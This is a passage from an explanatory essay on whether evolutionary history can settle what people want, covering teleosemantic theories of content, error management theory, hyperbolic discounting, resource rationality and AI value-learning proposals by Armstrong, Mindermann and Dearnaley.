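A theory based on history also has the odd consequence that an exact copy of the cake eater, assembled by chance when lightning struck a swamp, would want nothing. The copy would reach for the cake, but it would have no ancestors. Many defenders accept this consequence. Papineau prefers to treat the theory as a discovery about actual creatures, like the discovery that water is H₂O, which imaginary cases can't refute. He grants that a real copy would refute it. This protects the theory, but it doesn't make history seem any more important to someone who wants to help, since few people would ask about the copy's ancestors before responding to its cries for help.

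### The frog that snaps at flies

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that selection history could not determine what a mental state represents, and his main example was a frog. A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark, often a fly, moves across its field of view. The brain state that links the sight to the snap could represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing. Selection history fits all three answers, because frogs with this state snapped at small dark things, and so caught flies, and so got fed.

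Fodor thought the problem arose because selection is "extensional", meaning that it depends on the occasions when a trait helped, however anyone describes them. If nearly every small dark thing in the frog's past was a fly, "it helped when flies were there" and "it helped when small dark things were there" describe the same occasions. Papineau replies that biologists also ask why a trait helped, so they would ignore a contrived property that merely happened to be present whenever a frog caught food. This seems right, but as Papineau acknowledges, it doesn't solve the frog's problem. The frog's state helped by responding to small dark things and also by leading to flies, and a biologist needs both facts to explain why it spread.

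Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, relays Manolo Martínez's view of the choice as one between accuracy and usefulness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of a frog's 100 snaps are at small dark moving things, and 60 of those things are food. If the state represents a small dark thing, it is accurate 95 times, but only 60 of those times lead to a meal. If it represents food, it is accurate only 60 times, but each of those times leads to a meal. The frog's history gives us no reason to favour either accuracy or usefulness.

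The man with the cola is much like a frog that snaps at an airgun pellet. The cola satisfies his craving if he craves sweetness, but only seems to satisfy it if he craves sugar. Neander's test doesn't obviously help, because when he gets no sugar we still have to decide whether the craving has failed to perform its own function or has performed it in an unhelpful environment.

Millikan replies to Fodor that what the state represents depends on how the frog uses it. Snapping at a speck of dirt does the frog no good, and an edible insect of another kind is as good as a fly, so the state represents food. She has to assume that a state represents whatever must be true for its use to succeed biologically. Neander objects that success depends on many conditions. A male hoverfly that chases a female leaves descendants only if she is fertile and lives long enough to lay eggs. On Millikan's view,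 he would apparently be making a mistake if he chased a female that a bat was about to eat. Similarly, a human desire for sex would become a desire for sex with a fertile partner. Millikan has answered that a state can represent only what the animal can detect, but according to Bergman, Martínez argues that animals do detect these very specific conditions in the sense Millikan needs.

Neander says that the frog's state represents a small dark moving thing. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should, and she finds it strange to say it has made an error. She assumes that a simple, hard-wired system can't misrepresent anything while it is working properly. Her view could also imply that the frog represents the pattern of light on its own retina, since that is an even more immediate cause of the snap, and hardly anyone accepts this. Papineau adds that the state's effects are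 that the tongue moves, catches something and so on, and that "detecting small dark things" isn't among them. "Detecting" is the sort of notion the theory is supposed to explain.

Papineau has changed his answer. In 1998 he thought there was no fact about what the frog represents, because frogs don't have beliefs and desires. If a frog did want flies as such, its belief would be about whatever satisfied that desire. By 2016 he had decided that the frog's system for catching prey has the specific function of catching flying insects, while other parts of the frog swallow and digest them. The state therefore represents a flying insect. This requires him to assume that there is a correct way to divide the animal into parts with separate jobs.

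Bergman asks why the job isn't to catch flying insects that aren't poisonous, since no other part of the frog checks for poison. His question matters for the adoptive parents. If some other part of human psychology recognises one's own baby, then parental love has done its job once the child in its care is thriving. If no other part does, the job of parental love may be to look after one's own baby, in which case adoptive parents don't get what they want. It would be very surprising if the way the human brain recognises kin determined whether they had what they wanted.

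Paul Pietroski invented a case that separates the proxy from the effect more cleanly. Creatures called kimu have one predator, the snorf, which hunts at dawn and climbs badly. A mutation makes some kimu approach red things, so they climb hills to see the sunrise and survive. Pietroski thinks their new state obviously represents red. Papineau thinks that if the state only ever keeps them away from snorf, it may well represent the absence of snorf. If the kimu also used their eyes to find apples and avoid blood, he would agree with Pietroski. So on his view, the same response to red, with the same history of escaping snorf, could represent different things depending on what else the kimu do with their eyes.

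Bergman recommends accepting that some states have no single correct content. The word "bald" has no sharp boundary and is still meaningful, and the frog's state may be similar. His main evidence is that philosophers can't agree on which answer a successful theory ought to give, which is what we would expect if there were no right answer. He argues that this need not apply to human beliefs and desires, because we use them in reasoning, which narrows their content. Bergman's view seems the most plausible of these replies, but it doesn't help much here, because the value that a human brain puts on sweetness may be much closer to the frog's state than to a desire that someone can reason about.

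### Motives without a function

All these theories depend on the motive having a function. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned that biologists were too quick to assume that a trait has one. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on rounded arches. The arches of St Mark's in Venice made its spandrels unavoidable, but the mosaics in them are so fine that a visitor might think the architect wanted the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits are by-products like this, or spread by chance. They complained that when one story about a trait's usefulness fails, biologists tend to look for another without considering that the trait might have had no use.

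They also objected to the way biologists divide organisms into traits. The human chin looks as if it could have a function, but they regarded it as a result of how two parts of the jaw grow. Adoption raises the same difficulty. Selection may never have favoured a willingness to raise strangers' babies. If that willingness is the trait, it has no function, and on the effect version adoptive parents want nothing. If the trait is tenderness toward babies in general, it has a function and adoption is a by-product. Biologists who agreed on every event in human evolution could still disagree about how to divide people into traits.

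Adaptationists usually answer that complicated things that work well rarely arise by chance or as by-products. Papineau makes this argument about systems that gather information and use it to guide behaviour, and in his 1998 paper he applies it to human beliefs and desires. He agrees that nobody should accept every convenient story about a trait, but he can't see how such a system could have arisen except by natural selection. The argument is convincing for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show that each desire within it has a function.

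Papineau can answer that genes aren't the only things subject to selection. He also counts learning, in which a person keeps or drops habits according to their effects, and traits that children pick up from their parents. A desire for a new phone can then have a function even though no gene was selected for it. But this adds candidate functions for the cake eater's desire. Her inborn taste for sweetness may have the function of getting sugar, while years of her grandmother's baking may have given her craving for cake the function of comforting her.

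### Whether fitness is evolution's target

The forum post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution had no goal that contraception could defeat, although people sometimes describe contraception as a failure to achieve one. The post is mainly about whether evolution is a good analogy for training AI systems.

Its example is someone breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for lightness, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder selects the moths that look light enough: all 36 with two copies, 36 of those with one and 8 of those with none. If each selected moth passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark variant from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses, measured as copies passed on per original copy, are therefore 45 and 32.5. These figures measure how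 strongly the breeder favoured lightness. It would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness, because the variant for whichever colour the breeder favoured would have had the higher fitness.

In the wild, the traits that selection favours keep changing. English peppered moths were mostly light, then dark ones did better in sooty cities, and light ones became common again when the air cleared. Selection can even reduce a population's average fitness. Suppose some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours to death. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and bear less fruit than the bushes did, because they put so much energy into growing wood.

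According to the post, selection gave people separate desires for sex, for children and for looking after children, along with many that have nothing to do with children. How people weigh these desires depends on their circumstances. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. People also limited their families long before modern contraception. On this view, a couple who decide against children are weighing much the same desires as their ancestors did.

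A reader of the post objected that in the breeding example the breeder chooses a colour and fitness follows from that choice, whereas nobody chose dark moths in a sooty city. The moths spread because they survived and reproduced better, so it seems reasonable to call survival and reproduction the target and colour a means to it. This is a fair point about what explains the change. But natural selection doesn't aim at anything, so "target" is a metaphor whether it refers to colour or fitness, and neither use makes fitness a goal of the moths.

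The claim about contraception therefore reduces to the biologists' weaker one, that it is often maladaptive. People who use it haven't failed at anything unless they were trying to have as many descendants as possible. The post still relies on a bridge premise, though. It infers that people have the goals selection favoured, such as their children's survival, and its evidence is that parents visibly put a lot of effort into keeping their children alive. That is a sensible way to find out what parents want, but it starts from their behaviour and an assumption about what the effort shows.

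### What function narrows down

Function does rule out some accounts of what the cake eater wants. Selection didn't keep the human sweet tooth because it made people ill, so her craving isn't for illness. Given the malfunction test, it isn't for grandchildren either. It could still be for sweetness, sugar, food or comfort.

This matters to anyone who wants to help her. If the craving is for sweetness, a cake made with artificial sweetener would satisfy it and let her keep her resolution to eat less sugar. If it is for sugar, the cake would not give her what she wants, however much she enjoyed it. Giving her the cake and seeing whether the craving goes away would not settle which it is, because somebody would still have to judge whether it stopped because she had got what she wanted. Some philosophers define what satisfies a desire as whatever makes it stop, but *The Teleological Theory of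 Representation* points out that eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and that people stop wanting some things because they can't have them.

Suppose we agreed that her craving is for sweetness. Her resolution is a desire too, probably a learned one, and on Papineau's theory it is a desire to eat less sugar. The theory identifies what each desire is for but doesn't rank them. An economist assessing a sugar tax could accept both findings and would still have to choose which desire to count as what she wants.

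## Want or mistake: biases that were once useful

Evolution might also explain people's mistakes, which would help an economist choose between the cake eater's craving and her resolution. If psychologists could list the biases that selection built into the human planner, an observer could correct for them and treat whatever was left as a want. But much of the research on evolved biases shortens the list, because researchers argue that behaviour others had put down to irrationality was a good response to ancestral conditions.

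### A rustle in the grass

The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory in 2000. It covers judgements that people had to make without knowing the facts, where one kind of error did more harm than the other over evolutionary history. Haselton and Nettle's *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006) argues that selection should have favoured a bias toward the less harmful error. For example, stepping aside sooner than necessary because you expect a falling rock too early is less harmful than being hit because you expect it too late. Haselton and Nettle apply the idea to many kinds of judgement, from when an approaching object will arrive to how a person's social life will turn out.

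Suppose a woman hears a rustle in long grass. She loses 100 units of fitness if she ignores a predator and 1 unit if she runs from nothing. If the chance of a predator is p, she loses an average of 100p units by staying and 1 − p by running, because a run is wasted only when there is no predator. She therefore loses less by running when 100p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/101 (about 0.99%).

She is therefore better off running even when the chance of a predator is only 2%. Over 1,000 such rustles, she runs from 20 predators and 980 gusts of wind, and loses 980 units. A neighbour who always stays put is right 980 times but loses 2,000 units.

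The first woman would look badly biased if both women were scored on accuracy. But whether she runs depends on the odds she gives the predator multiplied by the number of wasted runs she would accept to avoid one attack. She runs when the product is above 1. Suppose she judges the odds correctly and would accept 100 wasted runs. At a 2% chance, the odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.02, so the product is about 2. Suppose instead that her brain inflates the odds a hundredfold, so that a 2% chance feels like 67%, and that she minds an attack no more than a wasted run. The product is the same at every level of risk, so she runs on exactly the same occasions.

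| Description | Chance she gives the predator | How bad an attack is to her, in wasted runs | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She overestimates danger | 67% | 1 | Accurate information about rustles |
| She strongly wants safety | 2% | 100, mostly because she hates being in danger | Somewhere that feels safe |
| She reasons well about unequal costs | 2% | 100, because of the injuries and what they would cost her | Anything that makes attacks less harmful |

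If the three kinds of brain use the same energy, women with each kind leave the same number of descendants. So selection could fix the product at 100 without fixing how much of it comes from belief and how much from desire.

A psychologist could ask the woman to bet on what is in the grass. If she bets as though the chance were 2% and runs anyway, most of us would drop the first description. That is reasonable, but it assumes that her bets reflect her beliefs better than her running does. Even then, the bet can't show which of the other two descriptions is right.

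Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, conclude that some biases should not count as flaws. They were answering a widespread view that human thinking has deep design defects. Other critics of that view had blamed badly designed experiments or argued that psychologists were judging people by the wrong standards. Haselton and Buss argue instead that showing someone has a bias does not necessarily show a flaw. The woman in the grass is an example, at least if a flaw means something that made her ancestors less likely to survive.

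That standard concerns design, and a person can meet it while falling short of her own standards. On the first description, the woman believes something false about the grass, and the false belief is an adaptation. She might be annoyed to find out. A later paper by Haselton and colleagues is titled *Adaptive rationality* (2009), but for anyone who cares whether her beliefs are true, a belief can be adaptive without being rational.

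Evolution can also explain why people think badly. *Evolutionary Psychology*, a topic page on LessWrong, describes evolution as an "idiot designer" and traces many human errors to brains that are not consistently well designed. Both approaches could be right about different biases. An observer using them to sort wants from errors needs to know which approach fits each bias, and often can't learn this from the evolutionary story alone.

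### When the costs change

Suppose the woman's descendant lives near a park, where the worst thing in the grass is a bad-tempered dog. She loses 10 units by ignoring it, instead of 100, so running makes sense only when the chance of a dog is above 1/11, or about 9%. She still runs when the chance is 2%. Over 1,000 such rustles she loses 980 units by running, when she would have lost 200 by staying put.

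Error management theory explains her behaviour well, as a level of caution that suited earlier conditions. She is making a mistake if she overestimates the danger, though her ancestor made the same mistake and survived because of it. But if she would accept 100 wasted runs to avoid one dog bite, she minds dogs more than other people do, and the change in how bites and wasted runs affect her fitness doesn't make her wrong.

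It would help to know whether selection gave her a fixed level of caution or the ability to learn how harmful different errors are and adjust. If she can adjust but still runs at 2%, after years of hearing how rarely the dog bites anyone, she looks more like someone with a strong want, whereas a fixed threshold looks more like a leftover reflex. Experiments could help to distinguish the two cases. But "leftover" only describes the reflex's history, and a parent's love for a child is just as old, so age alone doesn't show that the reflex is a mistake.

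The theory also needs figures for how much harm each error did to our ancestors, which nobody recorded. For predators, it is safe to guess that missing a real one did far more harm than fleeing a false alarm. It is much harder to say which error did more harm in judging a friend's loyalty or one's own prospects. The same arithmetic predicts optimism wherever failure does little harm compared with the benefit of success. If success gains 100 and a failed attempt loses 1, people should try whenever the chance of success is above 1/101. A researcher who finds people timid about one thing and hopeful about another can always suppose gains and losses that fit. Without separate evidence for them, she has redescribed the behaviour and can't use the result to decide what anyone wants.

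Sometimes the best choice depends on a threshold that an observer could easily miss. Johnson, Haselton and colleagues (2013) agree with standard economic models that organisms should avoid risky decisions when resources are plentiful and dangers few. Starvation changes this. Suppose a bird needs ten seeds to live through the night. One bush reliably gives eight, while another gives sixteen or none with equal chances. Both average eight, but the bird will die if it chooses the first bush and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the second. Someone who didn't know it needed ten seeds might think a bird that chose the second bush liked risk or had poor judgement. We can explain the choice without either, but only by assuming that the bird wants to live.

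### Impatience as a forecast

An evolved bias might explain the cake eater's evening impatience. In standard economic theory, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, which is called exponential discounting. People instead tend to discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting and usually count it as a bias, because it can make people abandon their own plans. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) shows how the same pattern could come from sensible reasoning about risk.

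A delayed reward may never arrive, because a rival eats the food or the person who promised the reward leaves town. Let λ be the hazard rate, the risk of losing the reward per unit of time. If λ is constant, the chance that the reward is still available after a time t is e^(−λt). Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, gives the example of a reward with a 60% chance of arriving, which is worth 60% of what it would be worth now. Someone who values a gamble at its average payoff therefore multiplies the reward's value by its chance of arriving, so a known, constant hazard gives exponential discounting.

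Usually nobody knows the hazard. Sozou represents this uncertainty with an exponential distribution of mean k, which makes low hazards more likely than high ones and has the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). To get the discount, we average the chance of survival over every possible hazard:

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic curve. It flattens because a reward that has lasted a long time probably has a low hazard. If nothing has gone wrong by time t, the best estimate of the hazard has fallen from k to k/(1 + kt). With k at 0.1 per day, the two curves soon separate.

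| Delay | Value if the hazard is known to be 0.1 per day | Value if the hazard is unknown and averages 0.1 per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 37% | 50% |
| 30 days | 5% | 25% |
| 100 days | Less than 0.01% | 9% |

So a person who discounts hyperbolically may be responding correctly to her uncertainty about how risky it is to wait, rather than showing a bias.

This works less well for someone who breaks her resolutions. Suppose eating the cake in the evening is worth 0.4 to the cake eater, leaving it gives her a good morning the next day worth 0.65, and k is 1/12 per hour. At eight in the morning, the cake is twelve hours away and counts for half its value, or 0.20. The good morning is twenty-four hours away and counts for a third of its value, or about 0.22, so she resolves to leave the cake. At eight in the evening, the cake counts for its full 0.4 and the good morning for half its value,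 or about 0.33, so she eats the cake.

But twelve hours have passed without mishap, so her estimate of the hazard should have fallen to 1/24 per hour. The good morning should now count for two-thirds of 0.65, or about 0.43, which is more than the cake. Someone who reasons as Sozou describes, and who keeps track of how the day went, would therefore keep her resolution. With these numbers, she must also believe in the morning that there is an even chance of something stopping her from having cake that evening, which is implausible if there is a bakery on the corner.

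Perhaps selection gave people the hyperbolic discount curve without the tendency to update their estimate of the hazard. A forager who was always finding new food faced a different unknown hazard with each find, so always discounting at 1/(1 + kt) might have worked about as well as careful inference. The cake eater would then be discounting like a forager even though her bakery opens every day. This is a reasonable evolutionary explanation of her behavior in the evenings, but it doesn't settle whether the impatience belongs to her planner or her reward function.

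A guarantee could settle part of this. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) model people who doubt that a promised payment will arrive, and separate the effect of this doubt from pure time preference. Pure time preference is caring less about something simply because it is later, and it would persist even if everyone was sure of the payment. Suppose we could convince the cake eater that the good morning will definitely come. If she then left the cake, her impatience was a mistaken forecast. If she still ate it, she might have a pure time preference or an old discounting habit that the guarantee doesn't change, and economists can describe either with the same curve.

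Computer scientists face the same choice when they build a program to infer wants. An early draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), re-examines one of the programs by Evans and colleagues. In that program, simulated diners walk around a grid of vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores. Some are "naive": a nearby doughnut store diverts them from their plans, and they don't expect it to. Others are "sophisticated" and know this about themselves. The program compares six kinds of planner while inferring the diners' tastes, and it does fairly well.

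The researchers had assigned the pull of a nearby doughnut to the planner in advance, but some results still left alternatives open, such as the diner being either naive or very noisy in his choices. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a diner who hardly cares where he eats can look just like one who chooses noisily. So the behaviour narrowed down the combinations of tastes and planners without identifying the tastes.

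### Stopping early to save effort

Thinking takes time and energy, and some apparent biases may come from using them sparingly. Psychologists call this idea resource rationality, and its best-known advocates are Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder. A resource-rational person uses the decision method that gives her the best results, counting the time and energy it takes against the benefits.

Suppose a shopper guesses the price of a bottle of wine by starting from a number she has just seen, which is £16 too low, and adjusting it. Each round of thought halves the remaining error. Each pound of error carries a penalty of 1, and each round of thought a penalty of 1.5. Her total penalty is 7 if she stops after two rounds, 6.5 after three, and 7 again after four. She should therefore stop after three, with a guess that is still £2 too low. Her guess leans toward the number she started from, which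 is the anchoring effect, but thinking longer would have left her worse off overall. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues have explained anchoring along these lines.

This helps someone inferring wants because the planner no longer has to be a long list of separate quirks. We can work out how the shopper ought to decide, but only if we know both what she wants and how hard she finds thinking. If she cared ten times as much about errors, she would think for six rounds and miss by only 25p. If she also found thinking ten times as hard, she would be back to three rounds and a £2 error. So we can't tell from the size of her error whether she cares little about the price or finds thinking hard.

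Many biases still look wasteful in a modern shop. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an evolutionary version of the idea, in which people's methods are the best available for an "ancestral" range of environments. They write that this could in theory redefine many biases as good uses of limited computation and give an observer priors about human planners.

They reject the extension because it seems extremely difficult to carry out and because it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. The early draft gives only the practical objection, that they knew of no usable algorithms for this kind of planning. The later objection, about goals, is much more serious because better algorithms wouldn't remove it.

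It is also slightly too strong, because a defender of the extension needs to assume only that people's goals correlated with fitness in ancestral conditions. Ancestral people who planned well for food, safety and company would usually have left more descendants, so selection could have improved their planning without making fitness their goal. Seeking sweet food correlated with fitness then, and this argument doesn't require that eating cake still does.

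The woman in the grass is a problem even for this weaker assumption. If she overestimates the odds of a predator a hundredfold but minds an attack no more than a wasted run, she has a poor planner and odd wants, yet she leaves as many descendants as a woman with a good planner and ordinary wants. The taste for food in Samuelson and Swinkels similarly makes up for a creature's bad estimates. An observer who assumes that ancestral planners were nearly optimal will favour the good planner and ordinary wants. That is sensible, but it comes from assuming that planners mostly serve wants, because selection would not favour either combination over the other.

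### An evolutionary theory of errors

*Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, which Roger Dearnaley posted on 23 December 2025, is a more ambitious attempt to use evolution in this way. Dearnaley, an independent AI alignment researcher who also wrote *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, presents it as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Dearnaley objects that nobody can be sure this process would arrive at a single answer.

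Dearnaley proposes to define human values as humans' evolved adaptations about which outcomes they prefer. These include a liking for flowers, seashores and temperatures of about 75°F (24°C), as well as shared intuitions about fairness. These adaptations can conflict. A person may want all the money in every bank vault in town, but the evolved compromises that let people live together count against her taking it. Dearnaley doesn't expect the adaptations to rank every outcome. They clearly rule out killing everyone, but they allow a range of answers on many other questions. He acknowledges that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of plausible stories that are hard to test.

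Dearnaley bases his theory of errors on mismatch. When evolved values fail in modern conditions, he calls the result maladaptive. His most controversial example is moral concern for AI systems.

Dearnaley begins with why people evolved to treat one another fairly. Other people have their own survival instincts and interests, and nobody could redesign them to be helpful, so the best strategy was often to form an alliance. An AI system, he argues, is something people build, as a beaver builds a dam. If its makers know how, they can build it to care about human welfare and not its own, which no evolved ally would do. He concludes that people who extend moral concern to such systems are applying a strategy for allies to something that isn't an ally. He calls this a "maladaptive category error" and compares it to trying to drink from a mirage. He thinks the error could lead to human extinction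 if the systems are very capable, because people might give power to machines that they should have made safe.

In his view, a human mind copied into a computer would still deserve moral concern because its motives evolved. He also says his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

That last point weakens the comparison with the mirage. A thirsty traveller who walks toward a mirage believes it is water, and will agree she was wrong when she arrives. Someone who worries about the suffering of AI systems may already know that engineers built them. If the systems couldn't suffer, she would be mistaken in the way the traveller was, but Dearnaley's argument doesn't depend on that. He has shown at most that her concern is bad for human survival.

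One commenter made a similar complaint from the other side. The commenter has a moral intuition that a sentient being's suffering matters, "full stop", and would not want to switch that intuition off even if it were a category error in evolutionary terms. The commenter also did not think that moral concern requires accepting a risk of extinction, since most people don't think that respecting someone's rights obliges them to put themselves in serious danger. A society could give AI systems the right to go into storage until it could look after them properly.

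Dearnaley replied that the situation is far outside the conditions to which human intuitions are adapted, and that people can reflect on where their intuitions lead and change them. He did not object to storage if it could be made safe. He said his framework is neutral on moral concern for weak systems and cautiously in favor of it for some badly aligned systems of about human ability. He firmly advised against building anything smarter than people that would want any moral concern.

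The commenter also accused Dearnaley of making a moral claim while denying that he was making one. Dearnaley answered that he was only giving practical advice of the form "if you do this, everyone will die, so if you don't want everyone to die, don't do it". He left readers to decide whether extinction is bad, and expected nearly all of them to think it is.

### From maladaptive to mistaken

Advice of that form can be good, but only because the reader wants to survive. If the prediction is right, it gives the commenter a reason not to hand power to a dangerous machine, which the commenter already agreed with, but no reason to stop caring about the machine's suffering when it is safely in storage.

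Dearnaley's post draws a stronger conclusion with less argument. It compares his claim about AI systems to the statement that eating too much sugar and dying of diabetes is "maladaptive — and thus also clearly a bad idea". This inference depends on an unstated premise, that whatever lowers a person's fitness is a mistake. The premise is easy to overlook here because almost everyone wants to avoid dying of diabetes. But contraception is often maladaptive too, and it isn't clearly a bad idea for a couple who have decided against children.

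A defender could restrict the premise to cases where the person would regret the result. That gives the right answer for contraception and diabetes. But we then have to work out what she would regret, and her lost fitness has no bearing on that. The defender could also say that fitness is only a rough guide, and that maladaptive behaviour is more likely than other behaviour to be a mistake. This might be true, but testing it would be circular, because someone would first have to decide which maladaptive behaviour was mistaken.

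"Maladaptive" is also ambiguous. Another commenter pointed out that human evolution seems to favour loyalty to one's own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley agreed about ancestral conditions, but said that thinking of one's tribe as a small group has become maladaptive in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons. The commenter replied that technologically advanced tribes are destroying one another now. Tribal loyalty may well endanger the species and still help the people who feel it to have more surviving children than their neighbours. Natural selection depends on that reproductive advantage, while Dearnaley's advice is about the danger to the species.

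Dearnaley is more cautious about sugar itself than his comparison suggests. He imagines AI systems asking whether they should respect people's love of sugar and fat, serve the values people would have if they had evolved for modern life, find some compromise, or invent better weight-loss drugs. He calls the love of sugar a maladaptive value, which still makes it a value, and he grants that what to do about it doesn't really follow from evolutionary psychology. He suggests asking what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were also somewhat more evolved. When a reader remarked that this sounded like a continuation of Yudkowsky's proposal, he admitted that the word "alternative" had been an oversimplification.

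He also observes that societies already let people eat what they like when little is at stake, and add warning labels, nagging and shame as the stakes rise. He says most people want this because they like sugar and don't want to die. By that standard, a woman who eats one slice of cake an evening might reasonably expect her neighbours to leave her alone. If her doctor finds that she is becoming diabetic, she may be glad of some nagging, and she can decide that without knowing why humans evolved to like sugar.

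## From shared ancestry to shared wants

Neighbours deciding whether to nag the cake eater need some view of what she wants. Most will form one within minutes of meeting her, usually that she wants to be healthy and finds cake hard to resist. She would probably agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning this from her behaviour alone, so the neighbours must be relying on something else as well. Perhaps they consult their own wants and expect hers to be roughly the same because she belongs to the same species.

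### A common faculty for reading wants

Armstrong has turned this idea into a simple model to answer an objection to his own theorem. The objection is that people estimate one another's wants from behaviour all the time, that the person observed often confirms the estimate, and that the estimate helps predict what she will do next.

In the model, everyone has an "empathy module", E, which takes a history of someone's behaviour and returns an estimate of her preferences. Everyone also has a prediction module, P, which uses that estimate to work out what she will do. Armstrong calls evolution "colossally lazy" and infers that these modules vary little from person to person. Let h_K be the history of the cake eater's behaviour in typical circumstances, and let H and J be two of her neighbours. Then:

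E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K)

The two neighbours watch the same woman and reach about the same view of what she wants. She can also apply her own module to herself, and she has more to go on, because she knows her own deliberations. Armstrong writes ȟ_K for this internal history and extends the formula:

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

The second approximate equality is the bolder claim, because it requires the neighbours and the cake eater to reach similar answers from different evidence. If that is right, the neighbours can learn roughly what she thinks she wants by watching her.

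In this model, the neighbours inherited the assumption that the theorem requires, so Armstrong accepts both his theorem and the objection. He recommends that people trust their intuition when judging other people.

He expects the modules to work well only in typical situations, and to start failing with people who have modified themselves arbitrarily, or with AI systems. He considers the *Star Trek* universe more typical than seventh-century China, because its aliens are slight variations on modern humans, while the Chinese of that period had very foreign ideas about hierarchy and good behaviour. He also says that the modules are only similar, not identical, across people and cultures.

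The cake eater's internal history is mostly about health at eight in the morning and mostly about cake at eight in the evening. Her own module may return a different answer each time, and the formula doesn't specify which answer her neighbours should match.

### What agreement is evidence of

Suppose each neighbour is right 80% of the time about questions such as whether she wants the cake. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64/68). But if they have the same module and make the same mistakes, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time, so a second opinion adds nothing.

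Armstrong explains the neighbours' agreement by their shared inheritance, but this also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Working out the 80% also requires knowing what she wants.

Most people who look at the Müller-Lyer illusion agree that one of its two lines is longer, but measuring them with a ruler shows that they are wrong. For wants, the closest we have to such a measurement is what the person says she wants and whether people's predictions turn out to be right.

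What she says she wants carries some weight, because she has evidence her neighbours don't have. But she interprets that evidence with the same kind of module they use. Suppose human modules tend to treat calm, articulate intentions as wants, and urges as interference. Then she and her neighbours would all conclude that she wants to be healthy, whether or not this tendency is a fault.

Successful prediction tests E and P together. A neighbour who thinks the evening cake is eaten out of weakness and one who thinks it is eaten because it is wanted will both predict cake tomorrow, so selection for predicting companions would not favour either reading. Armstrong himself says P's good record is unsurprising because the two modules evolved together.

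We could instead define what she wants as whatever her own module returns when she applies it to her internal history. Her neighbours would then be right whenever the second approximate equality holds. This definition is reasonable, but it is one of the assumptions Armstrong says he chooses because they fit his intuitions, and the neighbours' agreement can't show that it is right.

### How far the readings vary

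Armstrong's evidence that the modules differ between cultures is a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who asked people in the United States and Hindus in India to explain everyday actions. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a figure from a psychology textbook, shows that Americans gave a larger share of explanations based on someone's personality or attitudes, out of all those based on either the person or the situation. The gap was larger among adults than among children.

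Such a difference could affect how people infer what others want. Suppose the cake eater accepts a second slice at a wedding. One guest thinks she took it because she loves cake, and another thinks she took it because the bride's mother was standing over her with the plate. The second guest learns much less about her wants than the first. But Miller's study compared explanations of behaviour, and two people can explain an action differently and still agree about what the person wanted.

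The smaller gap among children suggests that people learn much of the difference as they grow up. That fits Armstrong's model if children start with similar modules and their cultures then train them differently.

Later studies found similar contrasts elsewhere. In *Culture and Cause*, American and Chinese students differed in how they perceived the causes of social events but not of physical ones, so the difference seems to be specific to social behaviour. English-language newspapers also put more weight on a criminal's character than Chinese-language newspapers did when explaining the same crimes. *Culture and Causal Cognition* describes East Asians as explaining behaviour by complex interactions between a person and her circumstances, and Americans as often attributing it directly to her character. National averages can hide differences within a country, and *Developing a Cultural Theory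 of Mind* reports that people in the United States vary in how they explain behaviour.

It is hard to say how much of the faculty is the same everywhere. In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, Lillard reviews ethnographic reports and experiments to ask which parts of the European-American understanding of minds are universal. Bender and Beller write that researchers have addressed culture's role in causal thinking "astonishingly rarely" and understand it poorly.

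Variation in how people explain behaviour also makes their agreement more informative. If an American and an Indian who explain most behaviour differently both think a thirsty man wants water, their shared answer doesn't come from habits of explanation peculiar to one culture. But it could still come from an assumption that all humans inherit.

### A few basic wants

People can often predict what someone wants without having seen them do anything relevant. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from more basic things the cousin probably values, such as health and an intact body.

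His proposal is that most human values derive from others in this way, which would let an AI system predict a person's attitude to things she has never encountered, including new kinds of catastrophe. He writes the value of an outcome o as:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake, and each Impact term is the difference that o makes, by her own beliefs, to the expected value of some further outcome x:

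Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

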